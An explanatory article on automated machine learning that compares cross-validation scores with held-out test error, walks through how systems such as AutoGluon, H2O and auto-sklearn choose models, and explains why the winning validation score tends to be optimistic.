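# Cross-validation scores and held-out test error in automated model selection

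## What do a cross-validation score and a held-out test score each measure?

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software builds a predictive model from a table of data and leaves few choices to the user. It tries many recipes for building a model, scores each one and returns the one with the best score. That score usually comes from cross-validation, in which the system repeatedly fits a recipe to part of the data and checks its predictions on the rest. Careful users also withhold some rows from the system and score the finished model on them, which gives a held-out test score. The two scores often differ, and sometimes they rank two models in opposite order.

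The problem is worst on small tables, which are common. Among the most-used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository for machine-learning data, more than half have fewer than 1,000 rows (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026, *Crossing the Validation Crisis*).

### Fitting, overfitting and the roles of data

In supervised learning, each row of the data holds some features (a patient's age, blood pressure, previous admissions) and an outcome (whether the patient came back to hospital within a month). A learning algorithm uses these rows to produce a fitted model, which predicts the outcome of a new row from its features. A loss function assigns each prediction a number that measures how wrong it is. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. For numerical outcomes, the loss is usually the squared difference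 between prediction and outcome.

The user wants to know the generalisation error, which is the average loss on new rows from the same source. Computing it exactly would take an unlimited supply of new rows, so every score in this field is an estimate made from the rows available.

The easiest estimate to compute is the average loss on the rows used to fit the model, but it is too low. As an extreme example, suppose a model predicts the outcome of the most similar row in its training data. Each training row is most similar to itself, so the model makes no training errors (unless two rows have identical features). This is true even if the outcomes are coin flips, but the model will be wrong about half of new flips. The model has overfitted, meaning that it has adapted to accidents of its training rows that will not recur.

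Most learning algorithms also have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before fitting, such as how many neighbouring rows to consult or how deep a decision tree may grow. Training error is a bad guide for choosing them because it tends to favour the settings that let the model adapt most to the training data. A candidate is a full specification of the preprocessing steps, learning algorithm and hyperparameter settings. Comparing candidates requires rows that were not used to fit them.

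Practitioners therefore usually divide the data into three parts. They fit models on the training rows, compare candidates on the validation rows, and leave the test rows untouched until every choice is final. A subset's role depends on how people use it, whatever they call it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, count any subset that guided a choice as development data, even if it only determined when to stop training.

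### Scoring one recipe on 100 rows

Suppose the table has n = 100 rows and we use cross-validation with k = 5 folds to score the candidate. The candidate fills in missing values with the column average, rescales the features, and fits a linear classifier with a given penalty on large coefficients.

1. Shuffle the rows and deal them into five folds of 20.
2. Put fold 1 aside. Run the whole recipe, column averages included, on the other 80 rows.
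3. Predict the outcomes of the 20 rows in fold 1 and count the mistakes. Say there are 3.
4. Discard that model and start again from scratch with fold 2 aside, then fold 3, and so on.

After five rounds every row has exactly one out-of-fold prediction, meaning a prediction from a model whose training data did not include that row. If the folds produced 3, 5, 4, 2 and 6 mistakes, the total is 20 out of 100 and the cross-validation score is 20%. As a formula,

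CV score = (1/n) × Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where yᵢ is the outcome of row i and ŷᵢ its out-of-fold prediction. Five and ten folds are the common choices, mostly out of habit. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, remark that there is still no principled way to choose k, and they show that the best number depends on the learning algorithm.

A single holdout split performs the same operation once, fitting the model on 80 rows and scoring it on the other 20. It requires one fit where cross-validation requires five. But only 20 rows count towards the score, so each mistake moves it by five percentage points, and a different shuffle would have produced both a different model and different rows to score it on. A held-out test set is also a holdout split, but the user makes it before the search starts, and the search never uses those rows.

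Cross-validation produces a score and five models, each trained on only 80 of the 100 rows. The usual next step is to discard the five models and use the same recipe to train a sixth on all 100 rows. The user keeps this sixth model, but it has no score of its own because no rows are left to test it on. Baygin and colleagues also note that a refitted model lacks an independent assessment unless another untouched test set exists. Strictly, the 20% score describes the five discarded models. The sixth is likely to be slightly better because it was trained on more rows.

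The difference between the five fold models and the final one is mostly negligible for overall error, but it can matter for the error within each class. In *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, Huang (2026) tested a simple classifier that picks a cut-off on one measurement, using 100 rows from each of two classes. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, 10-fold cross-validation gave a worse estimate of the error within each class than plain training error did. The cut-off moves a little from fit to fit. Near the best cut-off, a small move trades mistakes in one class for mistakes in the other, so the weighted total hardly changes while the two separate rates change a good deal. Someone who cares mainly about mistakes in one class, such as missed cancers, should not assume that the fold models are a good substitute for the final one.

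### Ranking candidates and estimating error

During a search, a score only has to put the candidates in the right order. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) write in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* that validation error is there mainly to rank configurations, and that its absolute value does not matter. Once the search is over, the value matters a great deal. For example, a hospital deciding whether to use the model needs to know if it is wrong one time in five or one time in three.

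Scores can rank candidates correctly without estimating their error rates accurately, and accurate estimates can still rank them incorrectly. For example, if three candidates have true error rates of 20%, 22% and 25%, scores of 26%, 28% and 31% are each six points too high but put the candidates in the right order. Scores of 21%, 20% and 25% are all within two points of the true rates, but choosing the lowest score would select the second candidate instead of the first.

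*Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (Wager, 2019) gives a less artificial example. It compares regression forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees, on simulated datasets of 1,600 rows and ten features. The forests were noticeably more accurate. Yet across 1,000 simulated datasets, the two methods had almost identical distributions of cross-validation scores, so a reader could not tell from a single score which method had produced it. Within each dataset, however, the forest consistently had the lower (better) score, so cross-validation kept picking the right method.

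Every outcome contains some noise that no model could predict. With squared loss, the cross-validation score is the sum of the average squared noise in the rows, the candidate's excess error, and a cross-term that shrinks quickly as rows accumulate. The noise part is by far the largest source of variation, and it is the same for both candidates because both predict the same rows. A few extreme outcomes therefore raise both scores together, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared increase.

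Wager proves that cross-validation picks the better of two methods with probability approaching one as n grows. The result requires that one method is clearly better, along with assumptions about how fast each improves with more data. This supports using cross-validation for model selection, but the result applies to large samples and two distinct methods. An AutoML run on 200 rows may compare hundreds of candidates that differ only in a penalty setting. Their excess errors are then nearly equal, so the noise that does not cancel can easily decide their ranking.

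The cancellation also requires both scores to come from the same rows. This is true when A and B are compared on the folds or on the test set, but not when A's cross-validation score is compared with A's test score.

### The error of one model and the average error of a recipe

A score used to estimate error could be estimating either of two quantities. Suppose the same source supplied a thousand different tables of 100 rows, and the same recipe were run on each. The thousand fitted models would have error rates that varied by chance, perhaps 18%, 21% or 24%. The score could be an estimate of the error of the particular model fitted to the user's own table, or of the average error across all thousand models.

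In *Cross-Validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023) define Err_XY as the expected loss on a new row given the training data (X, Y), and Err as the average of Err_XY over training sets of the same size. Err_XY matters to someone about to deploy a model, while Err is more useful to a researcher comparing algorithms.

The held-out test score estimates the first target, the error of the fixed model. Because the test rows had no influence on that model, the average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its error for any number of test rows m, as Eve and colleagues set out. Unbiased means right on average over possible test sets; with 20 rows, any single score can still be far off. If the user then pools the test rows with the rest and refits, the score no longer describes the model in use, because refitting creates a new, untested model.

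Bates and colleagues prove that, in one well-understood setting, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the refitted model's true error once the feature values are given, so it does not estimate that error. They assume independent rows, squared loss, and an outcome equal to a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. They also assume the model is fitted by ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors.

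The proof starts from the fact that the fitted model's quality depends on the training outcomes only through its estimated coefficients. Adding any linear function of the features to every outcome shifts each fold's model by exactly that function, so the out-of-fold errors don't change. The cross-validation score therefore depends on the outcomes only through the residuals, the part that a least-squares fit to all the rows leaves unexplained. A classical result says that the coefficients and residuals are independent when the noise is Gaussian, so the score is independent of the fitted model's quality.

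If the noise in one table pushes the coefficients far from their true values, the resulting model is worse than usual, but its cross-validation score does not reflect this.

The cross-validation score estimates the average error, Err, more accurately than it estimates the fitted model's error, Err_XY. When the number of features grows in proportion to the number of rows (and stays below it), and the features are also Gaussian, the correlation between the score and Err_XY goes to zero. The score's mean squared error is then larger for Err_XY than for Err by an amount of order 1/n. It was also larger for Err_XY in a simulation with 100 rows and 20 features. The same result holds for the score from a single split if the analyst refits the model on all the rows afterwards.

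Whether this holds beyond least squares has to be tested by experiment. In simulations with logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation between the cross-validation score and the fitted model's error. The correlation was larger than for least squares, but the score was still slightly closer to the average error. With a penalty on the coefficients, the score did track the individual model's error, though weakly. In *Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests*, Krupkin and Hardin (2023) simulated data with 10 or 100 uncorrelated features and found that cross-validation scores for random forest classifiers were closer to the fitted forest's own error than to the average error. But the difference between the two distances was always below 0.01, and it shrank as rows were added.

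That matters for AutoML, where a single search may include both linear models and forests. The theorem holds exactly for the simplest of these models and is only suggestive for the rest. It is also most relevant when there are few rows per feature. If the number of features stays fixed while the number of rows grows, the gap between the two targets shrinks faster than the noise in the score, and the distinction stops mattering in practice.

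An average score over many random splits can be closer to a fitted model's error than that model's own held-out score, because it is less noisy, even though it estimates a slightly different quantity. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, tested this on records of hourly bicycle rentals. They took 300 rows, fitted a random forest to some of them, and measured that forest's error on the remaining 17,079 rows of the dataset. When most of the 300 rows went to training and only a few to validation, the average score over many random splits was substantially closer to that error than the forest's own validation score was. With 80 rows for training and 220 for validation, the two were about equally close, and with smaller training sets the forest's own score tended to be closer.

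Suppose a user gives 400 rows to an AutoML system and keeps 100 back. When the search ends, model A has a cross-validation error of 18.0% and model B has 19.5%. The user then scores both refitted models on the 100 held-out rows, where A makes 21 mistakes and B makes 17. The two scores rank the models in opposite order, and the user has to decide how to interpret the disagreement.

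## How does an AutoML system use cross-validation to choose a model?

Models A and B were two of the candidates that a search tried on the user's 300 training rows. A real search might try anywhere from a few candidates to several hundred. The software returned A because it had the best cross-validation score of the candidates.

### The selection problem

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, put the problem into the form that later work still uses. They built a search over the classifiers in WEKA, a free package of learning algorithms, and named its task the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH. Lightly relettered, the task is to find

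(A\*, λ\*) = argmin over j and λ ∈ Λⱼ of (1/k) × Σᵢ L(Aⱼ, λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ).

An AutoML system chooses a learning algorithm, such as a random forest or logistic regression, together with its hyperparameter settings. To score each combination, it splits the training data into k folds. For each fold, it fits the algorithm with those settings to the other folds and measures the fitted model's error on that fold. The average of the k errors is the cross-validation score, and the system looks for the combination with the lowest score. It treats preprocessing choices as extra hyperparameters. In Auto-WEKA, for example, one hyperparameter switches feature selection on or off.

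The formula does not include generalisation error. The rows and folds are fixed, so exactly one candidate has the smallest average (ties aside), and a perfect search would find it. That candidate did best on these 300 rows but may not have the lowest error on new ones.

Thornton and colleagues combined the choice of algorithm and the choice of its hyperparameters into one by treating the algorithm as a hyperparameter. Every other hyperparameter is active only when the search has picked the algorithm it belongs to. Auto-WEKA's combined space has 39 algorithms and 786 hyperparameters. Even with at most ten values for each hyperparameter, there are more than 10⁴⁷ combinations, so a search can only sample the space.

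### One search from start to finish

The steps below follow one search on the 300 rows. A dagger (†) marks each step where a decision can depend on the validation labels, which are the recorded outcomes of the validation rows.

1. Shuffle the rows into five folds of 60. All candidates use the same folds.
2. Propose a candidate. † Some methods base the proposal on the scores of earlier candidates.
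3. Fit the candidate on 240 rows and predict the other 60, once for each fold. † Boosted trees and neural networks train in rounds, and the software often stops them when the error on the validation fold stops falling.
4. Compute the score from the 300 out-of-fold predictions. † If it beats the leader's score, the candidate becomes the new leader.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget of time or candidates runs out. † Some systems also stop when the scores stop improving.
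6. Combine several candidates into an ensemble. † The software picks the combination with the best validation score.
7. For yes-or-no outcomes, set the predicted probability above which the model answers yes. † The software tries many cut-offs and keeps the best.
8. Refit the winner on all 300 rows.

Each step marked with a dagger can fit noise. If three patients in the table had outcomes that no model could have predicted, a candidate that happens to get those three right scores one percentage point higher than an otherwise equal candidate that gets them wrong. This kind of luck can affect early stopping, the choice of leader, the ensemble weights and the cut-off.

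AutoML systems differ in how much information they take from the labels at each step. H2O AutoML, an open-source system from H2O.ai, uses cross-validation metrics for early stopping by default. According to its manual page, *H2O AutoML*, a model or grid search stops when its metric fails to improve by a set tolerance over three scoring rounds. Below a million rows, the tolerance is 1 divided by the square root of the number of rows, adjusted for missing values. For 300 complete rows that is about 0.06, so small improvements do not keep a model training.

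Auto-WEKA's preferred optimiser, SMAC, doesn't always compute all the folds. It scores a new candidate on one fold, then two, and so on, and drops it as soon as it does worse than the best candidate so far. This saves a lot of computing, since a bad candidate may need one fit instead of ten. But on a small dataset, a good candidate can be dropped because of a single fold. If a fold has 60 rows, one extra mistake raises the error rate on that fold by 1.7 percentage points.

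AutoGluon, an open-source system that began at Amazon, tunes the cut-off in step 7 by default for some metrics, including balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. A demonstration run in AutoGluon's tutorial, dated 28 November 2026 and made with a development build of version 1.6.4, uses 1,000 rows to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The calibration step checked 51 cut-offs, then 38 more on a finer grid. It moved the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.49 and raised the validation score from 0.8200 to 0.8213. The gain is tiny, but it comes from 89 further comparisons on the same labels that were used to choose the model.

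Systems also differ in the final model they return. H2O returns the refitted model. AutoGluon's *best* preset keeps the fold models and averages their predictions, while its *high* and *good* presets refit on all the rows. Since a refitted model has no score, AutoGluon's *TabularPredictor.fit* reference page advises users to check it on test data or, if they have none, to use the original model's score as an estimate.

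### Proposing the next candidate

The simplest way to propose candidates is random search, which draws algorithms and settings at random. It uses the cross-validation scores only to pick the final model, not to decide what to try next.

Bayesian optimisation uses the scores to steer. After each evaluation it updates a surrogate model, a cheap model that predicts a candidate's cross-validation error from its settings. For an untried candidate, the surrogate gives a predicted error μ and an uncertainty σ. In SMAC the surrogate is a random forest, and μ and σ are the mean and spread of its trees' predictions. The method then calculates how far below the leader's error c_min the candidate can be expected to land, counting a worse result as zero:

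expected improvement = σ × [u × Φ(u) + φ(u)], with u = (c_min − μ)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the best candidate so far has an error of 18%. One new candidate has a predicted error of 18.5% with an uncertainty of 0.5 points, and another has a predicted error of 20% with an uncertainty of 3 points. Their expected improvements are about 0.04 and 0.45 points. The second has a higher expected improvement despite its worse predicted error because its larger uncertainty gives it a real chance of being much better than the current best. SMAC also draws every second candidate at random, in case its surrogate is misleading.

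The tree-structured Parzen estimator, the other optimiser in Auto-WEKA, splits past candidates into the best 15% and the rest. It estimates how common each setting is in each group, then proposes settings that are common among the best and rare among the others.

In both methods, a score that is high by chance can make its candidate the top-ranked one, as it can in random search, but it also draws later proposals towards similar settings.

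A fixed portfolio sets the list of candidates in advance. AutoGluon's *How It Works* guide explains that the developers evaluated 1,310 models on 200 datasets and used the results to choose preset configurations and the order in which to train them. Hyperparameter search is off by default, so the scores on the user's own table do not affect which candidates the software tries, though they still determine which model is selected and how the ensemble is built.

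Portfolios and surrogates can also be combined. Witting, Yan and Viering (2026), in *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations*, describe each candidate by its scores on earlier datasets instead of by its settings. On TabArena, a benchmark of tabular prediction tasks, a simple linear surrogate with this description matched the tuned performance of more elaborate methods in roughly half as many trials. An even simpler rule, which ranks candidates by their past average and favours ones unlike those already tried, also beat those methods on average without using any scores from the current dataset. Scores from earlier datasets can evidently provide much of the guidance that a search would otherwise get from a small validation set.

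By 2026, the candidate models had changed. AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* release notes describe a top preset led by tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. That preset has seven configurations, while the older *best* preset has about 100. Google released another such model, TabFM, in June 2026. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) presents it as needing no training on the user's task. Language-model agents instead write new modelling code as they work, so they have no fixed list of candidates.

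### Ensembles from out-of-fold predictions

Most AutoML systems keep each candidate's out-of-fold predictions and use them to look for a combination that beats every candidate, so the user often receives an ensemble rather than the best single candidate.

A weighted ensemble averages the candidates' predictions, and AutoGluon sets the weights by greedy selection. It starts with one strong candidate, then repeatedly adds whichever candidate most improves the validation score of the average. The same candidate can be added many times, and its share of the picks becomes its weight. In the demonstration run, the first ensemble gave a neural network a weight of 0.941 and a boosted-tree model 0.059. The ensemble's validation score was 0.8142, compared with 0.8136 for the network alone.

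Stacking feeds the predictions into further models. The first layer of models uses only the original features. Each second-layer model uses those features plus one set of predictions from every first-layer model. These must be out-of-fold predictions, or the second layer would learn to rely too heavily on the first. Using out-of-fold predictions removes most of this problem, although some label information can still leak through the layers.

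AutoGluon fits each model with eight-fold cross-validation, stacks a second layer on the out-of-fold predictions, and finishes with a weighted ensemble. H2O AutoML builds one stacked ensemble from all its models and another from the best model of each family, and it learns how to combine the models from their cross-validated predictions. Both systems fit their ensembles to the validation labels, so an ensemble's validation score calls for the same caution as the leading model's.

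### Default settings

A user who accepts the defaults may not be using cross-validation. The table covers AutoGluon 1.6 (2026) and auto-sklearn 0.15 (2022), and its entries for the other systems are based on their online manuals. FLAML is an open-source library from Microsoft, and Azure automated ML is Microsoft's cloud service.

| System | Validation on a small table | Change with size | Picks the winner by |
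|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon, default (*medium*) preset | One holdout of 20% of the rows | Share falls to 1% at 250,000 rows | Holdout score |
| AutoGluon, *best* preset | 8-fold cross-validation with stacking | Software adjusts folds and layers to the dataset | Out-of-fold score |
| H2O AutoML | 5-fold cross-validation | Software may instead reserve some rows for fitting the ensembles | Cross-validation metric |
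| FLAML | Cross-validation or one holdout, chosen automatically | Choice depends on table size and time budget | Validation loss |
| auto-sklearn | One holdout of a third of the rows | None | Holdout score |
| Azure automated ML | 10 folds below 1,000 rows | 3 folds up to 20,000 rows, then a 10% holdout | Validation metric |

With 300 training rows, AutoGluon's default preset ranks its models on 60 rows, auto-sklearn on about 100, and H2O AutoML on all 300. AutoGluon's developers recommend the default preset only for quick prototyping, but users get it unless they choose another.

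Azure's rule has an odd jump at around 1,000 rows. With 999 rows, it uses ten folds, and each fold model trains on about 900 rows. With 1,001 rows, it uses three folds, and each model trains on about 670. Using fewer folds saves computing time, but the scores on either side of the threshold describe models trained on rather different amounts of data.

By default, if a holdout split leaves a class out of the training or validation set, FLAML adds the first row of that class to both. Microsoft's *Best Practices* page for FLAML calls the overlap minor and offers a slower setting that avoids it. One shared row is harmless in a large table, but in a table with four cases of a disease, it could be a substantial part of the evidence about them.

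The metric also affects which model ranks first. For two-class problems, H2O AutoML sorts models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In a sample leaderboard from December 2018 in its manual, a stacked ensemble leads with an AUC of 0.790. Sorting the same 22 models by mean error per class would put the fourth-place model, an XGBoost model (a type of boosted tree), first.

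### Reading a leaderboard with two columns

AutoGluon chooses its model by validation score, which its leaderboard always shows. If the user passes labelled test data to *TabularPredictor.leaderboard*, the function adds a column for the test score. Higher is better in both columns, so errors appear as negative numbers. The tutorial's printout orders the rows by test score, and the model at the top is not the one AutoGluon chose.

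The demonstration run had 24 models and a separate test file of nearly 10,000 rows. These are four of the 24:

| Model | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, second layer | 0.807 | 0.782 |
| Weighted ensemble of the first layer | 0.814 | 0.770 |
| XGBoost, second layer | 0.817 | 0.760 |
| Final weighted ensemble (selected) | 0.820 | 0.757 |

According to the log, the system chose the final ensemble as the best model before using any test data. On the test set, the ensemble tied for ninth place with a second-layer boosted-tree model, because it gave that model all of its weight. The neural network that did best on the test set ranked eighth by validation score. The validation and test rankings agreed much more closely on bad models, with five of the six worst by validation score also among the six worst on the test set.

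Thornton and colleagues found a similar reversal on a dataset of German credit applicants. WEKA's best classifier with default settings had a cross-validation error of 22.45%, and the one chosen by the SMAC search had 19.59%. On the 300 test rows, however, the default classifier had an error of 27.33% and the search's choice had 28.33%. The difference is only three rows, so the search probably did no real harm, but its gain of almost three points in cross-validation did not carry over to the test set. Across all 21 datasets, the search still had the lowest test error on 15, including the 11 largest.

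By default, H2O AutoML ranks models by cross-validation, and the user then scores the top model on test data. If the user supplies a table through the *leaderboard_frame* option, the software ranks all the models on that table instead. A user who passed in the 100 held-out rows would therefore get B, which made 17 mistakes on them, instead of A, which made 21, and would have no unused rows left to test B on.

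## Why does the winning cross-validation score look better than it should?

Model A won its search with a cross-validation error of 18.0%, then made 21 mistakes on the 100 held-out rows. A gap in that direction is normal, even when the software has no bugs and the user is careful. A low score can come from a good recipe or from luck with the particular 300 rows, and choosing the lowest score favours both. On average, the winner's score therefore understates its error on new data. The size of this understatement is the winner's optimism. Some authors call it meta-overfitting, and *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "winner's curse".

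### The lowest of several noisy scores

Suppose two candidates each have a true error of 20%, and each one's cross-validation score is independently either 18% or 22%, with equal probability. Each score is right on average. But the lower of the two is 22% only when both are 22%, which happens one time in four. The rest of the time it is 18%, so the lower score averages 19%.

In general, suppose K candidates have true errors μ₁, …, μ_K and unbiased scores S₁, …, S_K, so that the average of Sₖ over possible datasets is μₖ.

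1. The lowest score is never higher than any particular score: min S ≤ Sₖ for every k.
2. Averaging both sides over datasets gives E[min S] ≤ μₖ.
3. This holds for every k, including the candidate with the smallest true error, so E[min S] ≤ min μ.

Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, reach the same result through Jensen's inequality, without assuming independence or a particular shape for the noise. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if a truly best candidate always gets the lowest score.

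The search may also return a candidate that is not the best one it tried, and this widens the gap. The winner's optimism is the sum of two amounts, neither of which can be negative:

optimism = (E[μ of the winner] − min μ) + (min μ − E[min S]).

The left bracket is the expected test regret, meaning the expected increase in test error from picking a worse candidate than necessary. The right bracket is only optimism in the winning score, which does no harm unless someone believes the score.

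The final model, refitted on all the data, usually does slightly better than the fold models that produced the score. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that this counteracts the optimism in the winning score, and that nobody can know in advance which effect will be larger. With many folds, the fold models are nearly as good as the final one, so this effect is small, and with many candidates the optimism outweighs it.

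### How large the effect is for equally good candidates

The calculation is easier in terms of accuracy, where the winner has the highest score. Suppose all K candidates have the same true accuracy p, and each score is p plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let M be the largest of the K noise terms. For any positive number s,

exp(s × E[M]) ≤ E[exp(s × M)] ≤ K × exp(s²σ²/2).

The left inequality is Jensen's again. The right one holds because the largest of K positive terms is at most their sum, and each term has the average exp(s²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives E[M] ≤ (ln K)/s + sσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 ln K)/σ, which leaves

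E[M] ≤ σ × √(2 ln K).

This upper bound holds even when the noise terms are not independent (Nobel, 2023, *Gaussian Extreme Values*), but it is loose when K is small. For 50 candidates, it is 2.80σ. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a closer formula for independent noise, (0.2069 × ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴, which yields 2.25σ.

Suppose 50 candidates all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and each is scored on 100 rows. The standard deviation of one score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. This treats the 100 predictions as independent, which is only roughly true in cross-validation because the models trained on different folds share training rows. If the candidates' errors are independent of one another, the best score should be about 2.25 standard deviations above the true accuracy, or near 0.80 + 2.25 × 0.04 = 0.89. A user who relied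 on that score would expect an error rate of 11%, when the true rate is 20%.

Now suppose the 50 scores are correlated, with a correlation ρ of 0.8 between any two. Each score can then be written as

p + σ × (√ρ × W + √(1−ρ) × Zₖ),

where W is a single random draw that all the candidates share and Zₖ belongs to candidate k alone. W raises or lowers all 50 scores together. It averages zero over datasets, so it adds nothing to the expected height of the best score. Only the Zₖ part gives the search something to pick from, and its standard deviation is σ × √(1 − 0.8), or 0.018. The best score should now be near 0.84.

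| Rows scored | σ of one score | Best of 50, independent errors | Best of 50, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 300 | 0.023 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The number of rows affects the winning score more than the number of candidates does. With 100 rows and independent errors, going from 50 candidates to 500 raises the expected best score by about three points, from 0.89 to 0.92. With 50 candidates, going from 100 rows to 1,000 lowers it by about six points.

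The correlated column shows averages, and the winner's score can be much further off on a single dataset. With 100 rows, the shared term W moves all the scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Correlation reduces the upward bias in the winner's score on average, but it does not make the score precise.

### Why candidates make the same mistakes

If two candidates are each wrong on 20 rows out of 100 and their mistakes are independent, they would share about four mistakes and differ on about 32 rows, where one is right and the other wrong. At a correlation of 0.8, they share about 17 mistakes and differ on about six rows, which are the only rows where luck can separate them.

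Part of the overlap comes from unpredictable noise in the rows, which Wager's two methods also shared. If a patient returned to hospital because of a car accident, every candidate gets that row wrong. Nearly every candidate gets the obvious cases right. The candidates in one search also tend to be similar, since many use the same algorithm and differ in one or two settings. All of them train on the same rows in each fold, so an unusual set of training rows causes similar errors.

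In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared the mistakes of 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have agreed on 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%. At the models' average error rate of 24.4%, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' mistakes.

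Candidates from automated searches were also similar. Mania and colleagues trained 320 networks with randomly drawn hyperparameters on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, and the networks' agreement was again well above chance. In a search that used earlier results to choose new network designs, 20 randomly picked designs had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been independent.

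They also proved that similarity among models limits the largest gap between test and true error. Near-duplicates add little to their bound. Its main term depends on how many representative models it takes for every candidate to have a close match among them, and the full number of candidates appears only in a term that shrinks as the matches get closer. For the ImageNet models, this bound allowed about four times as many models on the same test set as the usual one. Image classification is very different from prediction on a table of 300 patients, and Mania and colleagues left open whether other tasks behave alike. The reasoning carries over, however, and in *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured a bias on OpenML tables about five times smaller than the σ√(2 ln K) bound.

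Real candidates also differ in quality, which the Gaussian calculation leaves out. If one candidate has a true accuracy of 0.80 and the other 49 are at 0.60, then on 100 rows luck will rarely be enough for one of the 49 to win, and the winner's score is nearly unbiased. Tsamardinos and colleagues list this gap between the best candidate and the rest as one of four things that determine the bias, along with the number of candidates, the correlation between them and the number of rows.

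They then measured the bias in simulations with 20 to 1,000 rows and 50 to 2,000 candidates. The winner's cross-validated accuracy was too high by up to 0.17. The bias shrank towards zero as rows were added, while adding candidates changed it fairly little. They also tested for the bias on real data, drawing 1,060 samples of 20 to 500 rows from nine datasets, cross-validating 610 candidates on each sample, and checking the winner on a large held-out part of the same dataset. The winner's cross-validated AUC was too high at 100 rows or fewer and close to right at 500. Their bootstrap method corrects this bias without training any more models. Paraschakis and colleagues cite similar figures from earlier work, with a bias of up to 0.2 in AUC at worst and under 1% with 1,000 rows.

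### Optimism in a full AutoML system

*Analysing the Overfit of the auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool* (Fabris and Freitas, 2019) reports an early measurement of overfitting in a complete AutoML tool. Fabris and Freitas ran auto-sklearn once on each of 17 datasets, for 30 hours, with AUC as the target. The software chose its ensembles using a single holdout set. After every iteration, they scored the current ensemble on a test set that the search never used.

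The final validation AUC exceeded the test AUC by 0.026 on average, but the gap was 0.008 or less on 11 of the 17 datasets. German credit (0.075), dorothea (0.088) and secom (0.174) account for more than three quarters of the total gap. On secom, which records a manufacturing process, the validation AUC was 0.877 and the test AUC was 0.702.

These three datasets had between 700 and 1,100 training rows, and none of the larger datasets had a gap above 0.023. But amazon and semeion, which are about as small as secom, had gaps of 0.003 or less. Their test AUCs were above 0.99, and when almost every candidate ranks almost every row correctly, the cross-validation scores have little noise, so choosing the highest one inflates it little.

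Each dataset had only one run and one split, so part of every gap is due to chance in how the data were split. The design also can't show whether the optimism came from picking the best of many candidates or from the optimiser fitting noise in the validation rows.

### Picking a maximum and adapting to the scores

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They ran random search and Bayesian optimisation 100 times on each of 48 classification and 16 regression datasets, with 250 candidates per run, and fitted 6.6 million pipelines in total. They split datasets with more than 3,000 rows into 1,000 training rows, 500 validation rows and a test set of the remaining rows, and split smaller datasets 40/20/40. They scored every candidate on both the validation and the test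 rows, but the search used only the validation scores.

In random search, the baseline, a candidate drawn at step 200 is no more likely to score well on the validation rows by chance than one drawn at step 1. The gap between validation and test accuracy, averaged over many runs and all the candidates proposed at a given step, should be about zero. The leader has a gap only because it was chosen for its high validation score.

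Bayesian optimisation proposes settings close to those of candidates that scored well, including those that did so by luck. Candidates with similar settings tend to get the same rows right, so the new candidates often benefit from the same luck. This similarity reduces the bias from picking the highest score, but it also makes the average candidate's score too high, not just the winner's, and increasingly so as the search continues.

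Schröder and colleagues found that pattern on the adult dataset, which has 48,842 rows of census data. Validation accuracy for the last candidates proposed by Bayesian optimisation was too high by about 0.8 points with a holdout and 0.5 with 10-fold cross-validation. For the final leader, it was too high by 2.2 points with a holdout and 1.3 with cross-validation. The formula above would predict 4.5 points for 250 equally good candidates with an accuracy of 0.85 and independent errors on 500 rows. The comparison is rough, and the real figure is lower, because the real candidates were neither equally good nor independent.

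When Bayesian optimisation selected a model on a holdout, the model's holdout score overstated its test performance by an average of 3.3 points on the 29 two-class datasets and 2.9 points on the 19 datasets with more classes. The median was 2.3 points for both groups. Ten-fold cross-validation was feasible on only four datasets, where the overstatement averaged 1.8 points and ranged from 1.0 to 3.7. The 3.3 and 1.8 averages come from different sets of datasets, so the results on the adult dataset are a fairer comparison of the two methods.

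The upward drift in the average proposal's optimism was statistically significant on 25 of the 29 two-class datasets and 16 of the 19 with more classes, but on only 3 of the 16 regression datasets. The drift was smaller on datasets with more than two classes (p = 0.03), as theory had predicted. That result is fragile, because Schröder (2024), a master's thesis with the same title, also tested 48 classification tasks and found that extra classes made no difference.

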